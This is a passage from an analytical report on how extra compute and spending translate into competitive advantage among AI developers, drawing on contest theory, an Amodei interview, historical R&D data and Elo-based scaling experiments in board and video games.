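Spending rises in proportion to k until k reaches 2, where the developers' combined spending equals the prize. At a k of 3, the formula gives spending of $75 million each for an even chance of winning $100 million, so each would rather stay out. But if one stays out, the other needs to spend almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to return. No pair of fixed budgets is stable, so the developers have to set their budgets unpredictably.

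In the limiting case, the higher spender always wins, so any fixed budget loses to one that is a dollar larger. In equilibrium, each developer therefore picks a budget at random, with every amount between zero and $100 million equally likely. A developer that spends $30 million against such a rival wins 30% of the time and breaks even on average, as it would with any other amount in the range. Each developer spends $50 million on average, so their combined spending equals the $100 million prize on average.

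The developers may value the prize differently. Both budgets contain the same factor p1(1 − p1), so the ratio of the budgets equals the ratio of the valuations, as long as fixed budgets are stable. If winning is worth twice as much to one developer, perhaps because it can also sell its models through its own cloud business, that developer spends twice as much as its rival. When k is 1, it then wins two-thirds of the time.

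### Amodei's equilibrium

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei used the logarithmic returns mentioned earlier to help argue that AI companies will make profits. In his example, which uses invented round numbers, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to train models and half to serve customers. The half that serves customers brings in $150 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion.

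Patel asked why such a developer would spend only half its compute on training, if progress is fast and more compute would speed it up. Amodei replied that going from 50% to 70% multiplies training compute by only 1.4. With log-linear returns, each dollar of the extra $20 billion is worth much less than the dollars before it, and the developer might do better to serve more customers or hire better engineers. The training share ends up "not 5%, not 95%" because a developer that trained nothing would fall behind and lose its customers, while one that served nobody would have no revenue with which to raise money and buy next year's compute.

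If effective compute grows by a factor of 14 a year, the lead-time formula gives a lead of about a month and a half for the factor of 1.4. On Amodei's numbers, each dollar of serving compute earns three dollars, so the developer would give up $60 billion of yearly revenue to get that lead. This is a poor trade if customers pay only a bit more for a slightly newer model, but it may be a good one if a six-week lead determines who wins a large prize.

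Log returns alone do not put the share anywhere near the middle. Let x be the share of compute used for training, and suppose that revenue per unit of serving compute grows as training compute to the power u. Total revenue is then proportional to (1 − x) × x^u, which is highest when

x = u / (1 + u)

A u of 1 gives Amodei's 50%, a u of 0.05 gives about 5%, and a u of 19 gives 95%. If revenue per unit grew only with the logarithm of training compute, the best share would fall towards zero as budgets grew. The 50% figure therefore depends on a second assumption, that revenue rises steeply with capability, which only revenue data can test.

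Amodei expects three or perhaps four companies to dominate the market, as in cloud computing, because entry takes enormous amounts of capital and expertise. He called the result a Cournot equilibrium, after a nineteenth-century model in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and the total determines the price. Each firm holds back a little, since extra output would lower the price of everything it sells. In a textbook version, the most any customer would pay is $100, demand rises steadily as the price falls, and each unit costs $20 to supply. The price is then $60 with one firm, $40 with three and $36 with four, and it gets close to $20 only when there are very many firms.

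Three such firms keep half of their revenue as gross margin, but they have to pay for training out of it. The textbook model has no research budgets. The contest function can fill the gap if developers divide the industry's gross profits according to what they spend on training. With n equal developers, total spending on training comes to

k(n − 1)/n

of those profits. For three developers and a k of 1, this is two thirds, which leaves a third as profit. In Amodei's example each developer has a gross profit of $100 billion ($150 billion of revenue less $50 billion of serving costs) and spends half of it on training, which corresponds to a k of 0.75. At a k of 1.5, three developers would spend everything. His positive margins therefore require a contest in which spending isn't too decisive, and with four developers the limit is lower still, at 1.33.

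He concedes that developers are losing money for now. In another of his examples, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and earns $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. But in the same year the company spends $10 billion on the next model. He expects profits to appear when training budgets stop multiplying. He thinks this must happen eventually, because the economy cannot grow as fast as the budgets do.

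### A rival that buys more, and the risk of bankruptcy

Earlier in the interview, Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more than buying $300 billion. Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is."

Which of them is right depends on the payment rule. If the market pays for the lead at a fixed rate, going from $300 billion to $1 trillion adds 1.2b to the lead and 1.2bV to income, whatever the competitor spends. If the market pays the winner, the benefit depends heavily on the competitor's budget. With a k of 1, a developer with $300 billion wins 23% of the time against a competitor with $1 trillion, and matching the competitor raises this to 50%. Against a competitor with $30 billion, the same increase raises the chance only from 91% to 97%. Patel's objection is sound for contests between developers of similar size, although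 the extra $700 billion pays for itself only if the prize is worth more than about $2.6 trillion.

Amodei granted that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. A developer has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, so the same trend would take it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If the company bought $1 trillion of compute on that assumption and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could keep it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach only $250 billion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a model of how a developer divides its chips, cites a report by one frontier developer that multi-year commitments made well in advance cover most of its compute.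 A developer that could resell spare capacity at a good price would run less risk, but a general shortfall in demand would lower that price too.

This reply is about the timing of revenue and would hold even if returns to compute were not diminishing. Its importance depends on what the loser gets. Leaving aside the price of the compute, if the loser gets nothing, a developer that can raise its chance of winning from 23% to 50% should accept up to a 54% risk of bankruptcy to do so. If the runner-up instead keeps a business worth half the prize, the acceptable risk falls to 18%. Amodei's caution therefore fits his forecast that several companies will prosper, but it would make much less sense for someone who expected a single winner.

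The risk also differs between rivals. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compares Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American data centres with the plans of much larger companies for 2026 alone: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and as much as $135 billion at Meta. Those companies have other large businesses that could absorb a mistake of a year or two. A developer without such businesses has to spend less than it would if it considered only the contest, so the threat of bankruptcy can widen the spending ratio between rivals that value the prize equally.

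### What economists have said since

Economists who have written about the industry since then disagree with Amodei mostly about profit margins. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that developers have an incentive to put every dollar they earn into the next training run, because rivals catch up with those that stop to collect profits. Their precedent is the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent all its revenue from the scanner on staying ahead.

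In the contest formula, three developers reinvest every dollar when k is 1.5. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also think the prize is smaller than developers believe, because customers can switch providers by changing a setting and cheap open models limit what anyone can charge. They compare $1.15 per million output tokens (the fragments of text in which providers bill) for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller prize should reduce spending in proportion, but it doesn't change the fraction of the prize that developers spend, which depends only on k and the number of developers.

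*Up the Stack* goes further and predicts that competition will push the price of running a model down towards the cost of producing the text, leaving developers little lasting profit. In economic theory, this happens when as few as two firms sell near-identical products and compete by cutting prices. Cournot's model, in which prices fall less, suits firms that must fix their capacity in advance, since a developer whose chips are already busy gains nothing by undercutting a rival. Amodei's account of reserving data centres years ahead supports his use of Cournot's model while compute is scarce. He also said that AI models differ more from each other than cloud services do. By the time the chip analyst Dylan Patel gave an interview later in 2026, developers were earning much more from compute than it cost them, and he pointed out that they could spend all of that profit on training.

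Sources also disagree about the number of competitors. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* supports Amodei on the cost of entry and notes that even Apple chose to rely on Google for its models. The OECD likewise calls the market highly oligopolistic, but it counts eight developers that offer the best combinations of quality and price, whereas three years earlier there were two. Eight equal developers with a k of 1 would together spend seven eighths of the prize.

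### Formal models of an AI race

Few formal models of AI races state how capability responds to resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), presents one that does. In the model, three developers use AI systems to build better ones, and each chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. At any given level of capability, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so quadrupling that compute doubles the rate. Available compute doubles every six months, and more capable models speed up the research. A developer that uses 50% of its compute for research takes 18 months to get from automated programming to systems better than the top human experts, and one that uses 25% takes 22.1 months.

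In this model, half of the final value goes to a single winner, and the developers split the rest equally. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. Twice the research compute brings a head start of 4.1 months and odds of 1.36 to 1, which corresponds to a k of about 0.44, so the contest is weak. Each developer also has a reason to go slowly, because faster progress raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all of them.

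Even so, the weak contest leads each developer to put 50% of its compute into research. That share would be 0.33% if the winner were drawn at random regardless of arrival dates, and 0.06% under a joint plan that maximised the developers' combined value. Halving the sensitivity of the prize to arrival dates cuts the share from 50% to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to 95%, the most the model permits. In Tullock's simple contest, the same changes would only halve or double spending.

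These results are not evidence about real decisiveness, because Gan chose the sensitivity so that the model would reproduce a research share of 50%. Revenue from customers also doesn't affect the developers' choices in Gan's model. They stop at 50% because they fear a catastrophe, whereas Amodei's developers stop there because they would lose sales by going further.

In Tullock's contest, each developer spends less as more join. With a prize of $100 million and a k of 1, each spends $25 million when there are two developers, $22 million when there are three and $19 million when there are four. In Gan's model, the research share instead rises as developers join, from 11% to 50% to 95%, mainly because each developer takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger it creates. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the incentive to race would disappear.

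*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose technology improves at a fixed speed until they decide to stop, so money plays no part. A company with technology x gets a share of the market proportional to e^(γx), where γ measures how strongly customers favour the better product. If x were the logarithm of spending, this would be Tullock's formula with γ as the decisiveness. Fudenberg and Koh find that steeper rewards encourage evenly matched companies to keep going but discourage a company that is well behind, since a little more progress would hardly increase its share.

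They also work out a Cournot case, in which better technology lowers a company's costs. With the textbook numbers used above, a company that halves its cost of $20 while its rival's cost stays the same raises its profit by 56%, and the rival's profit falls by 23%. The rival stays in business, as in the kind of market Amodei has in mind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead assumes that the winner takes the whole prize, and concludes that fear of coming second will outweigh every other consideration.

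An unsigned draft, *The Power Game* (2026), adds the market for chips. Two developers buy compute from a fixed supply, and the lead that a developer can gain in one period grows with the square root of the compute it uses. Because the supply is fixed, fiercer competition mostly raises the price of compute. If both developers double their budgets in such a market, neither gains on the other, and most of the extra money goes to the chips' owners.

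## Historical data from science, medicine, industry and weapons research

Governments, firms and historians recorded research effort and its results long before language models existed. Nearly all their records describe the progress of a whole field. The closest thing to a comparison of rivals is a study of ten countries' military equipment.

### Counting great discoveries

Rescher's law of logarithmic returns comes from his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher started from the observation that first-rate discoveries came at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. American spending on research and development, for example, grew by about 10% a year after the Second World War, doubling roughly every seven years. If a field makes one first-rate discovery a year throughout such a period, each doubling of spending brings about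 seven more discoveries, so the total grows with the logarithm of spending.

Rescher attributed this to the rising cost of instruments, in what he called an arms race against nature. Once scientists have found what their present instruments can detect, they need more powerful ones, and each step up costs a multiple of the last.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show that the spending caused the discoveries. Anything that rises steadily with time is a logarithmic function of anything that grows exponentially with time. For example, the calendar year also rose with the logarithm of American research spending, advancing by about seven years with each doubling. Fields whose budgets jumped or collapsed while others kept growing would provide better evidence.

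The inference also depends on how first-rate work is defined. In Rescher's formula, first-rate work grows with the logarithm of a field's total output, but one can also define a lower grade of important work that grows with the square root. If total output grows from 10,000 papers to a million, important papers increase tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while first-rate ones increase by only half. A historian who counted important papers would therefore find a power law in the same field. One who picked the ten greatest discoveries of every decade would find that the total rose linearly over time, regardless of how much scientists had achieved.

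*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tests the logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of people working in each field. The logarithm fitted except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law fitted better. Returns also fluctuated strongly, which Wagner-Döbler takes as a sign that science advances in cycles.

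Wagner-Döbler found no difference between physics and mathematics, which counts against Rescher's explanation because mathematicians of the period hardly needed instruments. When he looked at new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of outstanding people, mathematics showed constant or even increasing returns. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of a field's progress. One reason to agree is that a discipline may have room for only so many famous names at a time, however much its members discover.

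### Drugs, chips and crops

A regulator decides what counts as a new drug. Cotton-Barratt notes that the total number of drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell and colleagues (2012) estimate that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has halved about every nine years since 1950. If approvals hold steady, spending must therefore double about every nine years, and each doubling adds another nine years' worth of drugs, so the total number of drugs grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

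The cost per drug approval may have risen for reasons other than good drugs getting harder to find. If regulators demand larger trials, each approval costs more even when the supply of promising molecules is unchanged. Counting approvals also gives a minor variant of an existing drug the same weight as a cure for a fatal disease.

Transistor density is the best-known case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which Jones wrote with the economists Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. The paper found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 1* reproduced a graph from the study showing the number of researchers rising and their productivity falling.

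Research productivity here means the percentage growth of transistor density divided by the number of researchers. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) defends the use of percentages by arguing that each discovery shrinks transistors by some percentage. By this measure the returns are logarithmic, because each doubling of research effort adds about the same number of doublings of density.

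Transistor density, by contrast, grew far faster than the research effort behind it. Over a little more than four decades, effort doubled just over four times, while density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort thus came with about five doublings of density, a factor of 32. This is a power law with an exponent of about 5.

Crop yields grew much less. According to Slate Star Codex, Bloom and his co-authors found that crop research increased by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing at about 1% a year. If that took forty years, yields rose by about half, which implies a power law with an exponent between 0.13 and 0.22. According to the blog New Savanna (2018), the economists allow for such differences by estimating an elasticity, β, separately for each case. β equals 1 − φ in the equation for ideas that get harder to find, so when λ is 1,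 the returns parameter r is 1/β. β is about 0.2 for chips and, on the same forty-year assumption, between 4.5 and 8 for soybeans.

A forum comment, *constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs is the null*, objects that examples of inputs growing faster than outputs do not show that the input needed rises exponentially rather than, say, quadratically. The objection is fair, because a quadratic relationship also produces steady output growth from a faster-growing input. If the input needed rises with the square of output, 7% yearly growth in research produces about 3.5% yearly growth in output.

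A long data series can distinguish logarithmic returns from a power law only if output has changed a great deal. A soybean yield that starts at 100 and grows by 1% a year reaches 122 after twenty years and 149 after forty. A straight line between the same end points reaches 124.5 after twenty years, which is about 2% higher, and one dry summer can change a harvest by more than that. Corn yields grew by about 3% a year, but the rate appeared to be falling, as it would if farmers gained a constant number of bushels each year. Returns for corn, measured in bushels, may therefore be logarithmic, whereas chip density, which rose about two-millionfold, plainly followed a power law.

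### Falling production costs

Manufacturers have long known that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total volume produced doubles, a pattern called the experience curve. The percentage varies between goods, and 20% is typical for solar panels. At that rate, a product that first cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten. The curve is a power law, and at a 20% rate, cost is proportional to total volume to the power −0.32.

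Cotton-Barratt derives the curve from logarithmic returns by also assuming that producers put effort into finding savings in proportion to how much they produce, and that savings multiply, so two discoveries that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Each doubling of production then brings the same number of discoveries, and each discovery cuts the cost by the same percentage. If semiconductor production grows exponentially, the result is Moore's law. He concludes that the falling cost of chips and the rising cost of new drugs may come from the same process, although most people assume they come from opposite ones. The difference is that each chip discovery multiplies the benefit of the others, while each drug discovery adds one more drug to a list.

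| Record | What each doubling of effort brought | Shape in that unit |
|---|---|---|
| US drug approvals | Nine more years' worth of new drugs | Logarithmic |
| Transistor density | Density × 32 | Power law, exponent 5 |
| Soybean yield | Yield × 1.09 to 1.17 | Power law, exponent 0.13 to 0.22, but hard to tell from a logarithm |
| Production cost, at 20% per doubling | Cost × 0.8 | Power law, exponent −0.32 |

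If two rival manufacturers are on the same curve, a firm that has produced twice as much as the other always has 20% lower unit costs. Its advantage in dollars shrinks as the product gets cheaper, from $20 per unit at the start to about $2 after production has doubled ten times.

### Weapons and the countries that pay for them

Middleton, Bowns and colleagues (2006), in *The Effect of Defence R&D on Military Equipment Quality*, scored the equipment of ten nations from 1971 to 2005 and compared the scores with each nation's research spending as far back as 1951. Nations that spent more on research had better equipment, and the correlation was strongest with spending 10 to 25 years earlier.

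Comparing countries in the same year avoids the main weakness of Rescher's inference, because general technical progress over time cannot explain why one country has better tanks than another. But other differences between countries can still distort the comparison. For example, a rich country with good engineers may both spend more on research and build better equipment for the same money. Research budgets also change slowly, so it is hard to separate the effects of spending 10 years ago from those of spending 25 years ago.

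The UK government's *Defence Industrial Strategy*, published in December 2005, probably describes the same work. It cites a recent study, sponsored by the Ministry of Defence, of 11 countries and their research investment over the previous 5 to 30 years. According to the strategy, the study found "a sharp law of diminishing returns", and research gave a time advantage over equipment sold on the open market.

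Sharply diminishing returns might follow a logarithm, a square root or a curve with a ceiling. National defence research budgets differ enough to distinguish these. *Defense innovation* (Bellais, 2009) gives defence research spending for 2006 as about €58 billion in the United States, €4 billion in Britain and €1 billion in Germany. If equipment quality grows with the logarithm of spending, the American lead over Britain should be about twice the British lead over Germany. If it grows with the square root, the American lead should be more than five times the British one. A proper test would use budgets from earlier decades, because equipment quality lags behind research spending.

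The lag slows a country that is trying to catch up. The Ministry of Defence's *Maximising Benefit from Defence Research* (2006), which repeats the finding about research investment, shows that British defence research spending fell by 30% in real terms between 1994–95 and 2001–02. If the delay is 10 to 25 years, most of the damage from this cut would have appeared in the 2010s and 2020s, and a government that restored the money in 2006 would have waited until at least 2016 for much of the benefit. On a logarithmic curve, a 30% cut reduces quality about half as much as halving the budget would.

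The strategy's summary of the study comes from a department that wanted to protect its research budget and used the study to argue for sustained investment. The strategy also reports that the gap between Britain and the United States was growing, which on a logarithmic curve requires the ratio of their spending to rise. American defence research had grown quickly since 2002, but research takes ten years or more to affect equipment, so this growth could not yet explain a difference in equipment.

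Alach (2008), in *Slowing Military Change*, looks at progress over time instead of differences between countries. He compares successive American fighters, Soviet tanks and cruisers and finds that each new generation took longer to arrive and improved less on its predecessor. The P-51 Mustang went from requirements to operations in two years during the Second World War, the F-104 took four years in the 1950s, and the F-22 took 24, from 1981 to 2005. The causes he gives include scientific limits, rising costs, bureaucracy and the end of the Cold War.

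These figures measure time, not money, so they do not show the return on spending. They may also leave out much of what the money bought. Alach mentions that designers had turned to qualities harder to measure than speed or range, and that, judging by exercise results, the F-22 is about ten times as capable as other modern fighters. An air force can therefore make small gains on the traditional measures and still win nearly every engagement.

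### When rivals use each other's research

A field's historical progress can be a poor guide to how far one competitor will get ahead of another. Cotton-Barratt gives an example in which medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life per decade. At those rates, each doubling of research comes with about 14 more months of healthy life. But a country that spends twice as much on medical research as its neighbour should not expect its citizens to have 14 more months of healthy life than its neighbour's, since doctors in both countries read the same journals and prescribe the same drugs.

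The historical curve for the whole chip industry probably overstates how far a firm would fall behind a rival with twice its research effort. Research effort on chips took about ten years to double, so if the smaller firm had to make every discovery itself, the curve would put it ten years behind, with one thirty-second of the transistor density. A lag that long would be surprising between real chipmakers because they buy machines from the same suppliers and hire each other's engineers.

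Spillovers matter even in weapons research, where secrecy is strict. The UK government valued the knowledge Britain received through exchange programmes with allies at around £280 million a year, when the Ministry of Defence was spending about £500 million a year on research. Other countries could buy advanced systems on the open market. Civilian firms also led in computing and communications, and American businesses were spending more on research in those technologies than the entire US defence research budget.

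A small change to the lead formula shows the effect. Suppose that a share s of each developer's research becomes available to its rival, and that the rival can use it as well as its own. The first developer then has the benefit of R1 + sR2, the second has the benefit of R2 + sR1, and

Lead = b ln[(R1 + sR2) / (R2 + sR1)]

| Share of research that reaches the rival | Lead with twice the spending | 10 times | 100 times | Highest possible lead |
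|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69b | 2.30b | 4.61b | No limit |
| One tenth | 0.56b | 1.62b | 2.21b | 2.30b |
| One half | 0.22b | 0.56b | 0.68b | 0.69b |

If any of the leader's research leaks to the follower, the lead stops growing with the logarithm of the spending ratio and approaches a ceiling of b ln(1/s), where s is the share that leaks. This happens because the follower receives more from the leader as the leader spends more. If a tenth of the research leaks, no budget can produce a bigger lead than outspending the follower ten to one would produce under complete secrecy. A follower that lacks the skill or equipment to use what it learns would benefit less, which amounts to a smaller s.

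Yet if both developers double their budgets, the better one's capability rises by b ln 2 whatever the value of s. Data on only the field's best results and total spending would therefore show the same logarithmic curve whether half the industry's research leaked or none did. But a tenfold spending advantage produces a lead four times as large when nothing leaks as when half does.

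## Experiments with game-playing programs

Researchers can build two game-playing programs that differ only in compute and have them play each other thousands of times. The results show how much extra compute helps against a rival, which the historical records could not show.

### From Elo ratings to decisiveness

Chess players and programmers measure playing strength with the Elo rating. If two players have ratings r1 and r2, the first should on average score

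E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r2 − r1)/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

The rating is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which each player has a strength γ and the first player's expected score is γ1/(γ1 + γ2). In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare this to a lottery in which each player holds γ tickets and a single draw decides the game. The rating is proportional to the logarithm of the strength, r = 400 log10 γ.

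Suppose that a program's rating rises by s points with each tenfold increase in its compute, C. Its strength then rises by a factor of 10^(s/400), so strength is proportional to C^(s/400), and the odds between two such programs are

(C1/C2)^(s/400)

This is Tullock's contest function with a decisiveness of

k = s/400

Neumann and Gros (2022) set out this conversion in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They say that power laws in playing strength had sometimes gone unnoticed because they appear as straight lines when researchers plot Elo ratings against the logarithm of compute.

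A slope of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a k of 1, as in the search tournament described earlier. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a player that keeps the best of many independent attempts. A steeper slope means that extra compute improves a program more than additional independent attempts alone would.

Ratings are comparable only within one group of players. A rating of 1800 earned against other programs is not the same as 1800 earned against people (*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, 2026).

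### Hex

The most complete experiment is in Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Researchers can make the game harder by enlarging the board.

He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method from DeepMind. An AlphaZero program learns by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations to improve on the move its network first suggests. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and used about 700 million games to rate them.

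On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute is flat at first, while the programs play no better than at random. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and flattens again at perfect play. In the linear part, the rating rises by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so k is 1.25. When Andy Jones instead rated every program by its games against a single top program, the data were noisier and the slope was 600 points, which gives a k of 1.5.

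He summarised his slope by saying that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. He compared this to a game of drawing random numbers, which works like the search tournament and has a k of exactly 1. Neumann and Gros noticed that his measured slope implies a higher k, which they put at about 1.3. The difference is small at twice the compute, where a k of 1.25 gives a win rate of 70% instead of 67%. At ten times the compute, the weaker program wins one game in 19 if k is 1.25, compared with one in 11 if k is 1.

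The limit set by perfect play matters more than the exact slope. On the 9×9 board, about three hours of training on one graphics card produced a program within 50 Elo points of perfect play. No opponent can expect to score more than about 57% against such a program, however much its developer spends. But each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much compute as a 9×9 board, and a richer developer could stay ahead over a much wider range of budgets.

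Andy Jones also measured how far training compute can substitute for compute during play. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search per move. An outspent developer can therefore make up for a tenfold disadvantage in training compute by searching about 15 times as much on every move. Training is done only once, but the extra search is repeated in every game, so this approach suits a single important match but is a poor choice for a program with millions of users.

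### Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

Neumann and Gros ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces, rotating a quarter of the board after every move. They rated 1,326 AlphaZero programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. In both games, strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55 when the network was the best size for the compute budget. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added 220 Elo points, less than half the gain in Hex.

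The straight-line trend again ended at perfect play. The largest Connect Four programs came within ten points of a perfect solver.

In a third game, Oware, in which players move seeds around a board, the exponent was 0.37. Neumann and Gros could not explain why their exponents were so much lower than the one for Hex. They suggest that the cause may be differences between the games, or that the Hex networks grew in both depth and width while theirs grew only in width. They left most training settings at default values and warn that better tuning could change the numbers. The evidence for a power law is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value of k.

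With the 0.55 exponent, a program with twice its opponent's compute has odds of 2^0.55, or 1.46 to 1, and scores 59%. Ten times the compute gives odds of 3.5 to 1 and a score of 78%, and a hundred times gives odds of 12.6 to 1 and a score of 93%.

### Decades of chess and Go programs

These small games allow controlled experiments, but nobody had competed hard at them. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on programs that people built to win. The data cover 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 Go programs since 1990. Each tenfold increase in computing power came with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, which gives a k of about 0.6 in both.

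Thompson and colleagues' data have the same weakness as Rescher's data on discoveries. Later programs had both faster hardware and better algorithms, and the fitted line has no separate term for the date, so any improvement that arrived alongside greater compute is counted as an effect of compute. They report that compute explains 88% of the variation in chess, leaving 12% for everything else, including algorithms. But they also cite a finding that a modern chess algorithm would have reached Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 processor. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in the 1990s, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Its engineers had expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points, which corresponds to a k of 0.5.

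In Go, compute explains only 49% of the variation in ratings. A typical program's rating was about 400 points above or below the fitted line, as much as a 40-fold difference in compute would produce. Part of this spread must come from imprecision in the ratings, which the researchers had to infer from human opponents' ranks and handicaps. Even so, a Go programmer with a better method could probably beat a rival with many times the computing power.

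### A newer test in single-player games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the test to games without an opponent. They trained programs for Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. To obtain Elo ratings, they ran every program on the same 1,024 test levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

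Straight lines fitted to runs covering a hundredfold range of compute had slopes of 241 rating points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, close to the figures for Connect Four and for decades of chess. The lines predicted the best ratings at ten times the largest fitted budget to within 45 points, but at a hundred times that budget they were about 80 points too high in both games. From ten to a hundred times the largest fitted budget, programs with the recommended network size gained about 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax. Gains from extra compute may be starting to shrink, or the recommended settings may have been less suitable for the largest runs.

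The regularity also depended on the unit used to measure performance. When Zheng and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to average game scores, its predictions were much less accurate, and in Craftax it did not even fit the original data.

| Game or method | Elo per tenfold compute | k | Score with 2 times the compute | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% |
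| Best of many independent attempts | 400 | 1 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| Go programs since 1990 | 246 | 0.62 | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 | 0.61 | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% | 78% | 93% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 93% |
| Oware | 148 | 0.37 | 56% | 70% | 85% |

The percentages apply only where ratings still follow the straight line, and the chess and Go rows include whatever better algorithms contributed.

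### Where the straight line fails

A larger network can play worse than a smaller one. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), ratings in Checkers and Oware rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware programs with different training settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play did not cause the decline. In these games many different openings lead to the same few endings, so those endings appear very often in training. The larger networks got better at them and worse at the early positions that decide games. Zheng and colleagues saw a brief reversal of this kind in Craftax. A developer can avoid most of the damage by testing several sizes and keeping the best, but the tests use part of its budget.

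Returns to compute during play also tend to diminish, even on the Elo scale. For *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, then varied how many continuations it searched before each move. Its rating was 2,456 with 100 searches, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 points, and k fell from about 1.2 to 0.3.

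Two things besides search itself may have flattened this curve. The program ran up to 16 searches in parallel at the larger budgets, and parallel searches cannot use each other's unfinished results. Draws also became more common, rising from 24 of 100 games without search to 56 with the most search. A draw counts as half a win for each side, which keeps scores near 50% even when one player is better.

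Liu and colleagues found a similar slowdown in language-model agents, which write and test computer code. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, and rated each agent at each budget by comparing its best solution so far with other solutions. Several agents at first gained more than 400 rating points per tenfold increase in tokens. By the largest budgets all four were gaining less, so it would have been better to spend the next tokens on a fresh start and keep the best result. In one programming contest, the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the two agents in the comparison.

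### Beating a rival and beating a champion

Thompson and colleagues conclude from the slopes they measured that steady improvement requires exponentially more computing power, and will become hard to afford as chips stop getting cheaper. Four years later, Fogelson, Thompson and colleagues described the chess and Go results as power laws in playing strength. The two descriptions are consistent. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same 242 points to a chess program's rating and multiplies its odds against a rival with the original amount of compute by about four, from even to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 65 to 1.

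Against an opponent that doesn't improve, the advantage saturates. Thompson and colleagues give the chess program Stockfish 13 a rating of 3547, compared with 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the highest any human has reached. A gap of 665 points implies an expected score of 98% for Stockfish. At 242 points per tenfold compute, a program with a hundred times Stockfish's compute should score 99.9% against Carlsen. It would gain two percentage points against him but score 94% against Stockfish itself. (The figures for Carlsen are rough, because he earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against programs.)

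Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat human champions, so a customer who wants only that should pay almost nothing for the better program. They classify win rate as a measure on which a small budget eventually catches up, and playing strength as one on which it may not. A developer whose program must beat the other one in a tournament has good reason to pay for the extra compute.

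### What games leave out

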